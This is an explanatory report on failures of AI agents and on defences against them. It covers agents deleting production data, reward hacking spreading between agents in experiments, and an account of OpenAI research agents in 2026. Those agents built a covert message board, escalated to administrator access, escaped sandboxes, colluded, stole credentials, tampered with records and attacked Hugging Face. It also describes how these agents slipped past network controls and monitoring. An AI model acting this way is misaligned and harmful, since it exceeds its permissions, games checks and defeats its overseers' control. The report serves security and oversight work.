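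Counting types of action instead of records has a similar weakness. Replit's agent was building an application, which involves repeatedly changing the structure of a database, so the command that destroyed Lemkin's data was of a familiar type. PocketOS's agent probably deleted storage volumes much less often, so comparing its request with a baseline might have flagged it as unusual. But an alert that a person had to read would still have come too late, because the deletion took nine seconds.

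Baselines are more useful when they describe the thing being protected. A table of executives rarely drops from 1,200 rows to none, whoever makes the change, and an exchange's wallets have a normal range of outgoing transfers. Binance's alert on large transfers worked this way. To prevent the loss, though, a system must hold the action until someone checks it, which also delays legitimate actions of the same size.

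Binance says it has expanded its AI-based detection of unusual behaviour. This might help detect a hijacked laptop, since the attackers' habits could differ from the engineer's. Binance has not published a false alarm rate or a test against an intruder who copies the engineer's habits.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

As with Copilot, the alternative is to limit what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. The oldest version of this idea is "least privilege", which means giving each account only the permissions its task needs. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever commands the agent issued. Lemkin's agent could have kept building with an account that could read the live database but not change it.

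Token expiry adds some protection. If PocketOS's token had lasted only an hour, the copy in the old file would have been useless. Expiry would have protected Binance less, because the attackers controlled an engineer's computer and could have waited for him to obtain a new token. Requiring him to touch a physical security key for each deployment would have protected it better, although an intruder on his computer could still try to trick him into approving a deployment he didn't intend.

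Binance had promptly replaced this engineer's credentials in June. The new ones were exposed in October because his job still required deployment access and the attackers came back through a colleague. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the incident as saying that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to wallets. Attackers can still target people with privileged access when there are only a few of them.

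The main burden of restricting agents' access is labour, because someone has to decide which permissions each task needs, and an agent's tasks are hard to predict. If the permissions are too narrow, jobs fail halfway and staff are tempted to grant broad access to get them finished. Short-lived tokens can expire during long tasks, and an outage at the service that issues them can stop every agent that depends on it. Revoking a credential is also more disruptive when many agents share it. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developer laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work.

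### Separate test and live systems

Replit's main fix was to give the agent its own development database, so an agent that deletes everything it can reach destroys only a copy. This protection doesn't depend on a detector, and it would have prevented Lemkin's loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

The separation has to cover credentials as well as data. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but it could reach a token that also gave access to the live system. At Binance, an engineer's token gave permission to deploy software to servers that could reach the wallet-signing service. A stricter design would accept only deployments that had passed through a separate build system and a second person's review, so the attackers would have had to compromise those too.

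Keeping test and live systems separate means that companies have to maintain a second set of systems similar to the first. Tests on a small or outdated copy can miss faults that appear only with real data, but copying real customer records into a test system creates another place from which they can leak. Finished work also still has to move to the live system, and that step remains dangerous, so companies usually require approval for it.

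### Approval for irreversible actions

Lemkin told the agent to do nothing without permission, which in effect asked for an approval step. But this was only an instruction, and the model could fail to follow it. An enforceable approval step is built into the program that carries out tool calls, or into the database, and blocks the action until a person approves it.

The company must then decide which actions to hold. "Delete this volume" is an obvious candidate. The command in the Replit case is harder to classify, because a change to a database's structure can be harmless or can destroy data, depending on what the database contains. A rule that held only commands containing the word "delete" might have let it through. Holding every structural change would have stopped it, but would also have stopped much of the agent's ordinary work.

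Too many approval requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people agree without checking. If an agent asks for approval 120 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would see a harmful request about once every eight days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have been fine. Asking only about irreversible changes to live systems would make requests rarer and easier to take seriously.

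Approval can also fail when the reviewer is careful. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in an attack that the FBI also attributed to TraderTraitor. Bybit's staff approved the transfer because the attackers had altered the web page staff used to review it. At Binance, the attackers controlled the computers of at least three engineers and submitted transfers outside the normal withdrawal process. To stop those transfers, Binance would have needed an approval step at the signing service, using a device that the attackers did not control and that showed the amount and destination on its own display.

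A fixed hourly limit on how much the signing service can send would avoid some of these problems, since it needs no human attention until someone reaches it. But it would delay large legitimate transfers, and an attacker could still steal up to the limit.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

Both companies that lost data by accident recovered it from backups. Lemkin used Replit's rollback. In Crane's case, the same request deleted the live data and the nearest backups, but Railway held another set that the agent's token could not delete. A backup reliably protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials do not let it alter or delete the backup. Delayed deletion also helps by giving people time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent.

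Backups require storage and regular practice at restoring, because an untested backup may not work. Restoring also loses whatever changed since the last backup, so a company that backs up once a night could lose up to a day's orders or bookings. Backups that nobody can delete early make it harder to honor a customer's request to erase personal data, and delayed deletion means paying for storage the company no longer wants.

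Binance could not recover the stolen money by restoring data, and it could not reverse the transfers, so it had to ask others to block them. Its partners helped freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and the FBI published addresses linked to the thieves so that other exchanges could refuse the funds. Binance covered its customers' losses itself. It had suspended deposits and withdrawals while it checked its systems, and on November 26, four weeks after the theft, it announced that withdrawals were working again, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026).

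## Experiments on how faults spread between agents

In each of the Replit and PocketOS accidents, a single agent did the damage. When agents work in groups, they read one another's code, plans and notes, so one agent can build on another's mistake. This can happen without anyone stealing a credential or any agent exceeding its permissions. Several research teams measured this spread in 2026, mostly by planting a fault in one agent and counting how many others adopted it.

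### Cheating copied from teammates

The largest study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), concerns reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid fixed the predictions and analysis in advance, then ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents (counting each agent once for every round it took part in).

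Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted submissions that cheated and rejected correct ones.

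Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Other models behaved similarly. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

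Agents began cheating without any attacker involved. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 34% of the agents that then saw it cheated. That experiment had no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat, so some of the 34% might have cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that when every correct solution to a problem fails,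 even a rejected cheat shows agents a method that works. Deleting the rejected code might stop the copying, but nobody has tested this.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one test with unlabelled code, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the file had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

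Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest work, and nothing was labelled. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

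Copying accounted for only part of that rise. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up about 3% of the live agents, so most of the 11% must have started cheating without seeing another agent cheat. Some may have cheated because they saw others fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while almost none did when given an empty file. On the second problem that Vaid gave to the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

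The comparison between 44% and 2% also doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because agents with a cheating neighbour were mostly in places where cheating was already common. The experiments that changed only a label are stronger evidence of cause. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, though, so the percentages may not apply to agents that approve refunds or manage servers.

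### False facts, plans and unfinished work

Ordinary false information can spread just as thoroughly. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

How far a false claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In a LangGraph team, where a supervisor passes work to several workers, a false claim planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while the same claim planted in a worker reached 9.7% of the team. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) also finds that spread depends on where an error starts, which agents communicate with each other, and which agent's output the system finally uses.

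*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that faults spread because an agent typically accepts a doubtful result as a valid basis for its own work, whereas a human colleague might question it.

Reward hacking can also pass between different models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models to cheat on coding tests and then showed their code to other models as reference material. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the cheat in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in about 25% of cases, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed.

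The cheat could spread through a written plan alone, without any code, when another agent carried out the plan. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common after the agent that started it had left, as the code comments justifying it grew more persuasive.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested what happens when an agent inherits unfinished work. The earlier steps had prepared a prohibited action, and the agent's only new instruction was "Continue". In the main test, four models carried out the action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 10–90% when they received the same harmful request directly. On normal tasks, they did something prohibited in 0–5% of cases. Each model faced only 20 scenarios, once each. The test also covered only a single handover, so it doesn't show whether the behaviour would continue down a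 long chain.

There is also evidence that messages can be hard to spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find messages that would persuade agents to pass them on. Some spread well between pairs of agents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass them on, and a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely. The search found no message that would spread through a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted it and agents were more suspicious. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

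Copying is harder to measure outside an experiment. OpenAI's research agents shared a message board in 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### A simple model of spread

A short formula gives a rough idea of when one fault becomes many. Suppose each faulty agent's output could reach *n* others, each recipient accepts the fault with probability *p*, and checks block a share *d* of these faults before the recipients read them. The expected number of new faults from each faulty agent is:

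R = np(1 − d)

With *n* = 5, *p* = 0.3 and no checks, R is 1.5. The expected total number of affected agents, including the first, is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5² and so on, which passes 256 at the eleventh step. At 30 seconds a step, that takes five and a half minutes. If checks block half of the faults, R falls to 0.75 and the expected total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.75), or four agents.

| Time | Steps | Faulty agents, no checks | Faulty agents, checks block half |
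|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 min | 4 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 4 min | 8 | 75 | 3.7 |
| 5.5 min | 11 | 257 | 3.9 |

Cascades tend to die out when R is below 1, a threshold that also appears in the epidemic model that Wu and colleagues adapt to agents. In this example, checks only have to block more than a third of the faults to bring R below 1. But if *p* were 0.94, the share of agents in Vaid's teams that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, checks would have to block more than 79%.

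R is an average, so luck matters early on. Even when R is 1.5, there is about a 17% chance that all five recipients reject the first fault, which ends the cascade.

A *p* of 0.3 isn't especially high for a believable falsehood. Xie and colleagues fitted a similar model to their experiments and found that the chance of passing on the false claim at each contact ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on how the agents were connected. Agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it.

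Hu and colleagues also account for honest work. In their version, R = *k*θ/*u*, where *k* is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is its chance of copying the cheat when exactly one example is a cheat, and *u* is its success rate when none are. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because agents solve fewer of them honestly, which leaves fewer good examples in the shared pool to dilute the cheats.

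The simple formula leaves out several things that matter in a real company. It assumes that every message reaches an agent without the fault, but agents' contacts overlap. At the last step in the table, it adds 86 new faults even though 171 of the 256 agents are already faulty. Many messages at that step would reach agents that already had the fault, so the real spread would slow down. Vaid's results weakly support this. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where neighbours shared neighbours and 34% in randomly linked ones, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

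The formula also treats each agent's decision as independent, even though copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. If 30% of models always accepted a certain false claim and the rest never did, the average *p* would be 0.3, but a company that used only one model would have an R of either 5 or 0.

Shared memory can make *n* very large. If 256 agents all read the same file and each accepts a fault with probability 0.3, one bad entry produces about 77 new faults in a single step. Something similar happened in a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that looked there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.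 The technology site tbreak reports that the group "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected in ways such as warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

### What security tools would record

None of these experiments tested commercial security products, but the agents' actions suggest what such products would record. In Vaid's study, honest and cheating agents had the same tools for reading files, writing code, running tests and submitting work, so EDR would log similar events for both. Identity and access management would show valid accounts, and data loss prevention (DLP) would detect no sensitive data leaving the company.

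A SIEM that collected the test results could even mislead staff. Because the cheating agents passed and the honest ones failed, an alert on failed tests would flag the honest agents, and the spread of cheating would look like an improvement in the team's work.

A rule that flagged sudden jumps in success might have caught the DeepMind agents when they cleared 34 problems in 27 minutes. It would also flag a real breakthrough, so someone would have to check the proofs. Investigators tracing the fault afterwards would need a record of which agent had read which library entry. EDR might log that an agent opened the library but not which proof it copied.

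A computer worm is usually easier to recognise. It is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, so security tools can look for its code. Its search for new machines also often causes unusual network traffic. The software's vendor can also fix the flaw that the worm exploits. Some worms disguise their code, but they still have to run it on each machine.

A fault may spread between agents without leaving the same code in each one. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own program. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes one such effect as spreading "as belief rather than as code", much as lawyers may repeat a made-up citation that they believe is real.

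Some messages between agents spread more like worms. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, messages that agents reworded often kept spreading but lost their original meaning. The messages that survived intact usually contained an instruction to copy the text exactly, which a tool could match by signature. They also spread best when an agent saved them in the file that holds its standing instructions. A tool that logged changes to that file could detect the spread however the message was worded, although it would also flag legitimate updates.

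### Circuit breakers and isolation

In software, a circuit breaker stops other components from calling one that is failing. Between agents, it can hold back messages from a suspect agent or pause the agents that depend on that agent. Isolation goes further and cuts an agent off from shared files, networks or tools. In the spread model, these measures can lower *n*, *p* or 1 − *d*, the share of faults that checks let through.

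Limiting how many other agents each agent can reach lowers *n*. In the earlier example, cutting *n* from five to three lowers R to 0.9, so the expected total is ten affected agents instead of hundreds. *Recursive Governance* (2026) works through a case with 17 agents. One fails, the circuit breaker blocks the six that depend on it, and the other ten keep running. This case is a calculation on a diagram of the agents' connections, so it doesn't show how well the breaker would detect a real failure. Fewer connections also mean useful information reaches fewer agents.

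Experiments by Vaid and by Papadopoulos and colleagues showed that warnings lower *p*. Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent taking over a task get fresh authorisation for any action that changes something, instead of treating the previous agent's plan as permission, but they have not measured how much this helps. A company could also use several different models so that its agents are less likely to all accept the same persuasive error, though different models can share weaknesses.

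Checks raise *d* only if they keep a fault away from other agents. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict these and sends them back for correction. Depending on how strict it was, the filter kept a planted falsehood out of the final result in 89–94% of runs. In a separate comparison, the falsehood stayed out in 2% of runs with no filter and 3% when the filter detected false claims but did not block them.

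Such checks add time and expense. The strictest version of the filter averaged 218 seconds per safe, usable result and used almost three times as many tokens as the fastest version, which averaged 150 seconds. Another safety tool, AGrail, kept the falsehood out in 79% of runs but produced a safe, usable result in only 11%. Hu and colleagues also found that AI reviewers blocked most cheats but rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when the researchers told them the code had passed its tests.

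A circuit breaker also has to act quickly. In the example with no checks, 13 agents would be faulty by the time an alert came at two minutes. If staff took another two minutes to respond, 75 agents would be faulty.

By then, stopping the original agent may achieve little. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured this in a smart-home system where a planner gave an assistant a faulty schedule. The assistant answered users and controlled a lamp, while a separate agent ran other devices and never read the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work, and the researchers compared several responses:

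| Response | Faulty lamp commands after the alert | Healthy commands from the separate agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 10 | Running |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 | Running |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 10 | Stopped |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 | Running |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 10 | Stopped |
| Airlock, selective block | 0 | 10 | Running, but cannot use the lamp |

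Rejecting the schedule failed because the assistant had already read it and stored its contents in memory. Airlock records what each agent has read, so it can find everything the bad data has reached. Its selective block removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant could keep talking to users, but its answers still relied on the faulty schedule.

When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, rejecting the schedule, worked better than Airlock. It kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct, while Airlock kept only nine correct. The best response therefore depends on how far the fault has spread, which a company can know only if it records what its agents read.

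Airlock also depends on a correct alert and on every message and device command passing through its controls. It doesn't cover agents that adapt to evade those controls. The first faulty lamp command that Airlock could still prevent came 7.6 seconds after the late alert. Airlock's own control messages sometimes took more than two seconds to reach the busiest part of the system, so a person who had to approve the response would have had about five seconds to decide.

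## OpenAI's research systems, May to July 2026: alerts and responses

In 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, created a shared space on an internal server for installing software, although they should have been working separately. In the experiments on copied cheating, the researcher had given the agents a shared file. Over about ten weeks, the OpenAI agents used their space to exchange notes, credentials and ways to reach the internet. In July, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

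OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. Staff investigated each one but didn't discover until July 20 that the agents had attacked another company. The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

### One server for many agents

OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside them. Many of these sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet and pass them on to the agents.

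This kept agents away from public websites, but it connected many sandboxes to the same server. Many runs also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so one agent could read what another had written there. Because the server had its own internet connection, an agent that could control the server's requests could use it to reach the internet from its sandbox.

A shared credential also makes logs less useful. If hundreds of agents use one account, investigators can't tell which agent read or wrote a file unless the log also identifies the sandbox.

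### From a file request to administrator access

The first messages came from agents that could not complete their tasks. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, and the failed attempt left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent could not reach a protein database it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

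The next day, other agents exploring the server found notes like this one and began leaving their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send web requests on their behalf (server-side request forgery). This gave them internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens, turning the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created their own administrator accounts, and by June 29 they were running commands on the server.

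The agents that gained administrator access were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw that it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products.

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. Staff investigated the next day, found the administrator-level break-in and shut the server down. They then rebuilt it, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and blocked the flaw in token renewal. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

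Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which stored messages in folder names instead of in files. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the first board was in use, so deleting the old messages did not remove any habits the model had learned from them.

The agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the company's systems. They also attacked OpenAI. On July 13 they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

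### Who used the board, and why

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

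Most agents on the board had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some of the 198 may be very hard, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the test's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board. An agent that has spent days on a task nobody has solved may therefore deserve closer monitoring, even if its tool calls look ordinary.

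The agents' goal would have been hard to guess from network logs. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would check whether they had found the flag by the intended method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

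OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigation didn't cover the sightings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Its findings therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did in July, but it didn't test OpenAI's account of the alerts. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

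The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly, and they could not run the unreleased model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading, and it made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice.

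### What each alert showed

OpenAI's staff had four main opportunities to discover what was happening:

| Date | What staff or tools detected | Response | What responders did not realise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders of the July 5 response | How far agents could escape their sandboxes by working together |
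| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue | Agents had gained administrator access the day before |
| July 5 | A monitoring system flagged problems after the Artifactory outage | Staff found the break-in, repaired the server and resumed evaluations on July 7 | Agents were cooperating across runs and could rebuild the board |
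| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Staff traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs | Agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which staff discovered on July 20 |

The June 27 alert was probably the best chance to stop the agents early. The tool correctly detected a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports to find services it can connect to. Responders also worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

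Scanning a network is a normal part of a hacking test, so the port sweep could have been innocent. The message board was harder to explain because the agents should have been working alone. Two days later, agents began running their own commands on Artifactory. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might have prevented that, although agents in other runs also knew how to use the server to reach the internet.

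The July 5 alert came from an outage, so the agents were detected because of their heavy traffic. Responders found unauthorised accounts and software on the server. Their repairs had some effect, as three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on July 6. But the repairs fixed particular flaws in Artifactory, and the agents soon found others. The agents still shared one server with an internet connection, and many still had tasks they couldn't solve.

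According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents using it in May. Other employees already had the information, so a new detector would not necessarily have helped it reach the response leaders.

Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the team that saw the activity in May decided not to intervene or report it to senior staff. OpenAI has said less about that decision and is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

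OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between July 8 and July 19, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. On July 9, a network control blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, a package server. A package server fetching files from the internet looks routine to a network tool, as did a browser contacting a Microsoft service in EchoLeak.

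The July 19 alert flagged unusual requests about accounts and permissions, made through Artifactory's roles. The requests came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the break-in while investigating the attack on its own systems.

Even after this alert, at 12:03 UTC, staff acted more slowly than the agents. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they had full control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

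Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it on July 17 as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Responders first linked the agents to Hugging Face on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

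In June and early July, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts, but staff misjudged how serious the activity was. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate because it did not warn the researchers running the evaluation. This criticism is fair for the period from July 8 to 19.

Before the attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company as part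 of an investigation into the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Why one agent's discovery became a cascade

This was a cascading failure in which agents used a shared store, Artifactory, to share ways around their restrictions. Any agent that found this board could read the others' posts, so one message could reach hundreds of agents. In terms of the earlier spread model, *n* is very large here.

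Shared credentials first let agents in different runs write to the same server, and later gave them a starting point for gaining administrator access. An agent could also pass on credentials it had found elsewhere. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board, so the others didn't have to search for them.

Agents reused one another's methods. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the result. Wijk and colleagues found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

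Some agents handed whole projects to other agents. The agent that started the main July board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which went on to direct hundreds of others. It assigned some of them to experiments that could prevent them from completing their own tasks but might help the group.

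Agents could also persuade one another to set aside their doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after recognising that its task did not allow it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to join the attack, and a few acted to stop transfers of private data, but the attack went on.

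Later agents could also benefit from earlier agents' work without exchanging messages with them. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, including the means to recover the stolen signing key. They used it to create a new administrator credential. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless staff had also removed the leftover material and replaced the key.

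Training may have spread the behaviour further. OpenAI found that during one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and more of them shared data with one another without permission. Some received rewards for tasks they had completed this way, which made the model more likely to repeat the behaviour. Even if a security team deleted every file the agents had left, the model might still tend to start another message board.

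### What it took to contain the agents

Early on July 20, responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. That day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and initially cut off all outgoing network access from the sandboxes. It later removed Artifactory from the sandboxes.

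OpenAI took longer to shut down the models. By July 23, it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the model weights, the files that contain the trained models. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. Staff then found another saved version from the same family still in light use, and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

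Events on July 12 show why halting one run would not have been enough. At about 01:30 UTC, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had the board's messages and credentials. On July 13, they copied some of Hugging Face's source code and stole Artifactory's signing key. The attack on Hugging Face ended the same day, after the company locked the agents out.

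The agents had also stored files and credentials with an outside service, so OpenAI could not remove them by deleting a sandbox. It had to arrange for their removal while preserving them as evidence. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised cluster, because an intruder with administrator access could have left other ways back in.

To contain a group like this, a company has to be able to stop every related run, revoke every credential the agents have used, and clear the places where they store information. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by task, agent or type of work.

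### Would monitoring the agents' reasoning have helped?

Models like these write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

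This is plausible, because many agents openly described what they were doing. One called the Artifactory storage "a covert mailbox among agents". Another acknowledged that it was using a leaked token to attack a third party, possibly outside the scope of its task. A port sweep doesn't show such intentions. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions on a small scale, apparently to fool the automated grader rather than people.

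But OpenAI made the claim after it had investigated the incident and used what it learned to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Those monitors should do well on this incident but may do worse on agents that misbehave differently. "More than a day" is also vague. The agents had regained internet access about three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, so even a page sent a full day before the breach could have come two days after they escaped.

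Neither OpenAI's technical report nor its summary gives a false alarm rate, which makes it hard to judge whether the system would be practical. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 harmless agents in a week and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would receive 200 false pages and, at 30 minutes each, spend 100 hours investigating them. A rate of 0.1% would mean 20 false pages and 10 hours of work. A monitor with either rate might have caught the July incident, but staff would be much more likely to take alerts seriously from the one with the lower rate.

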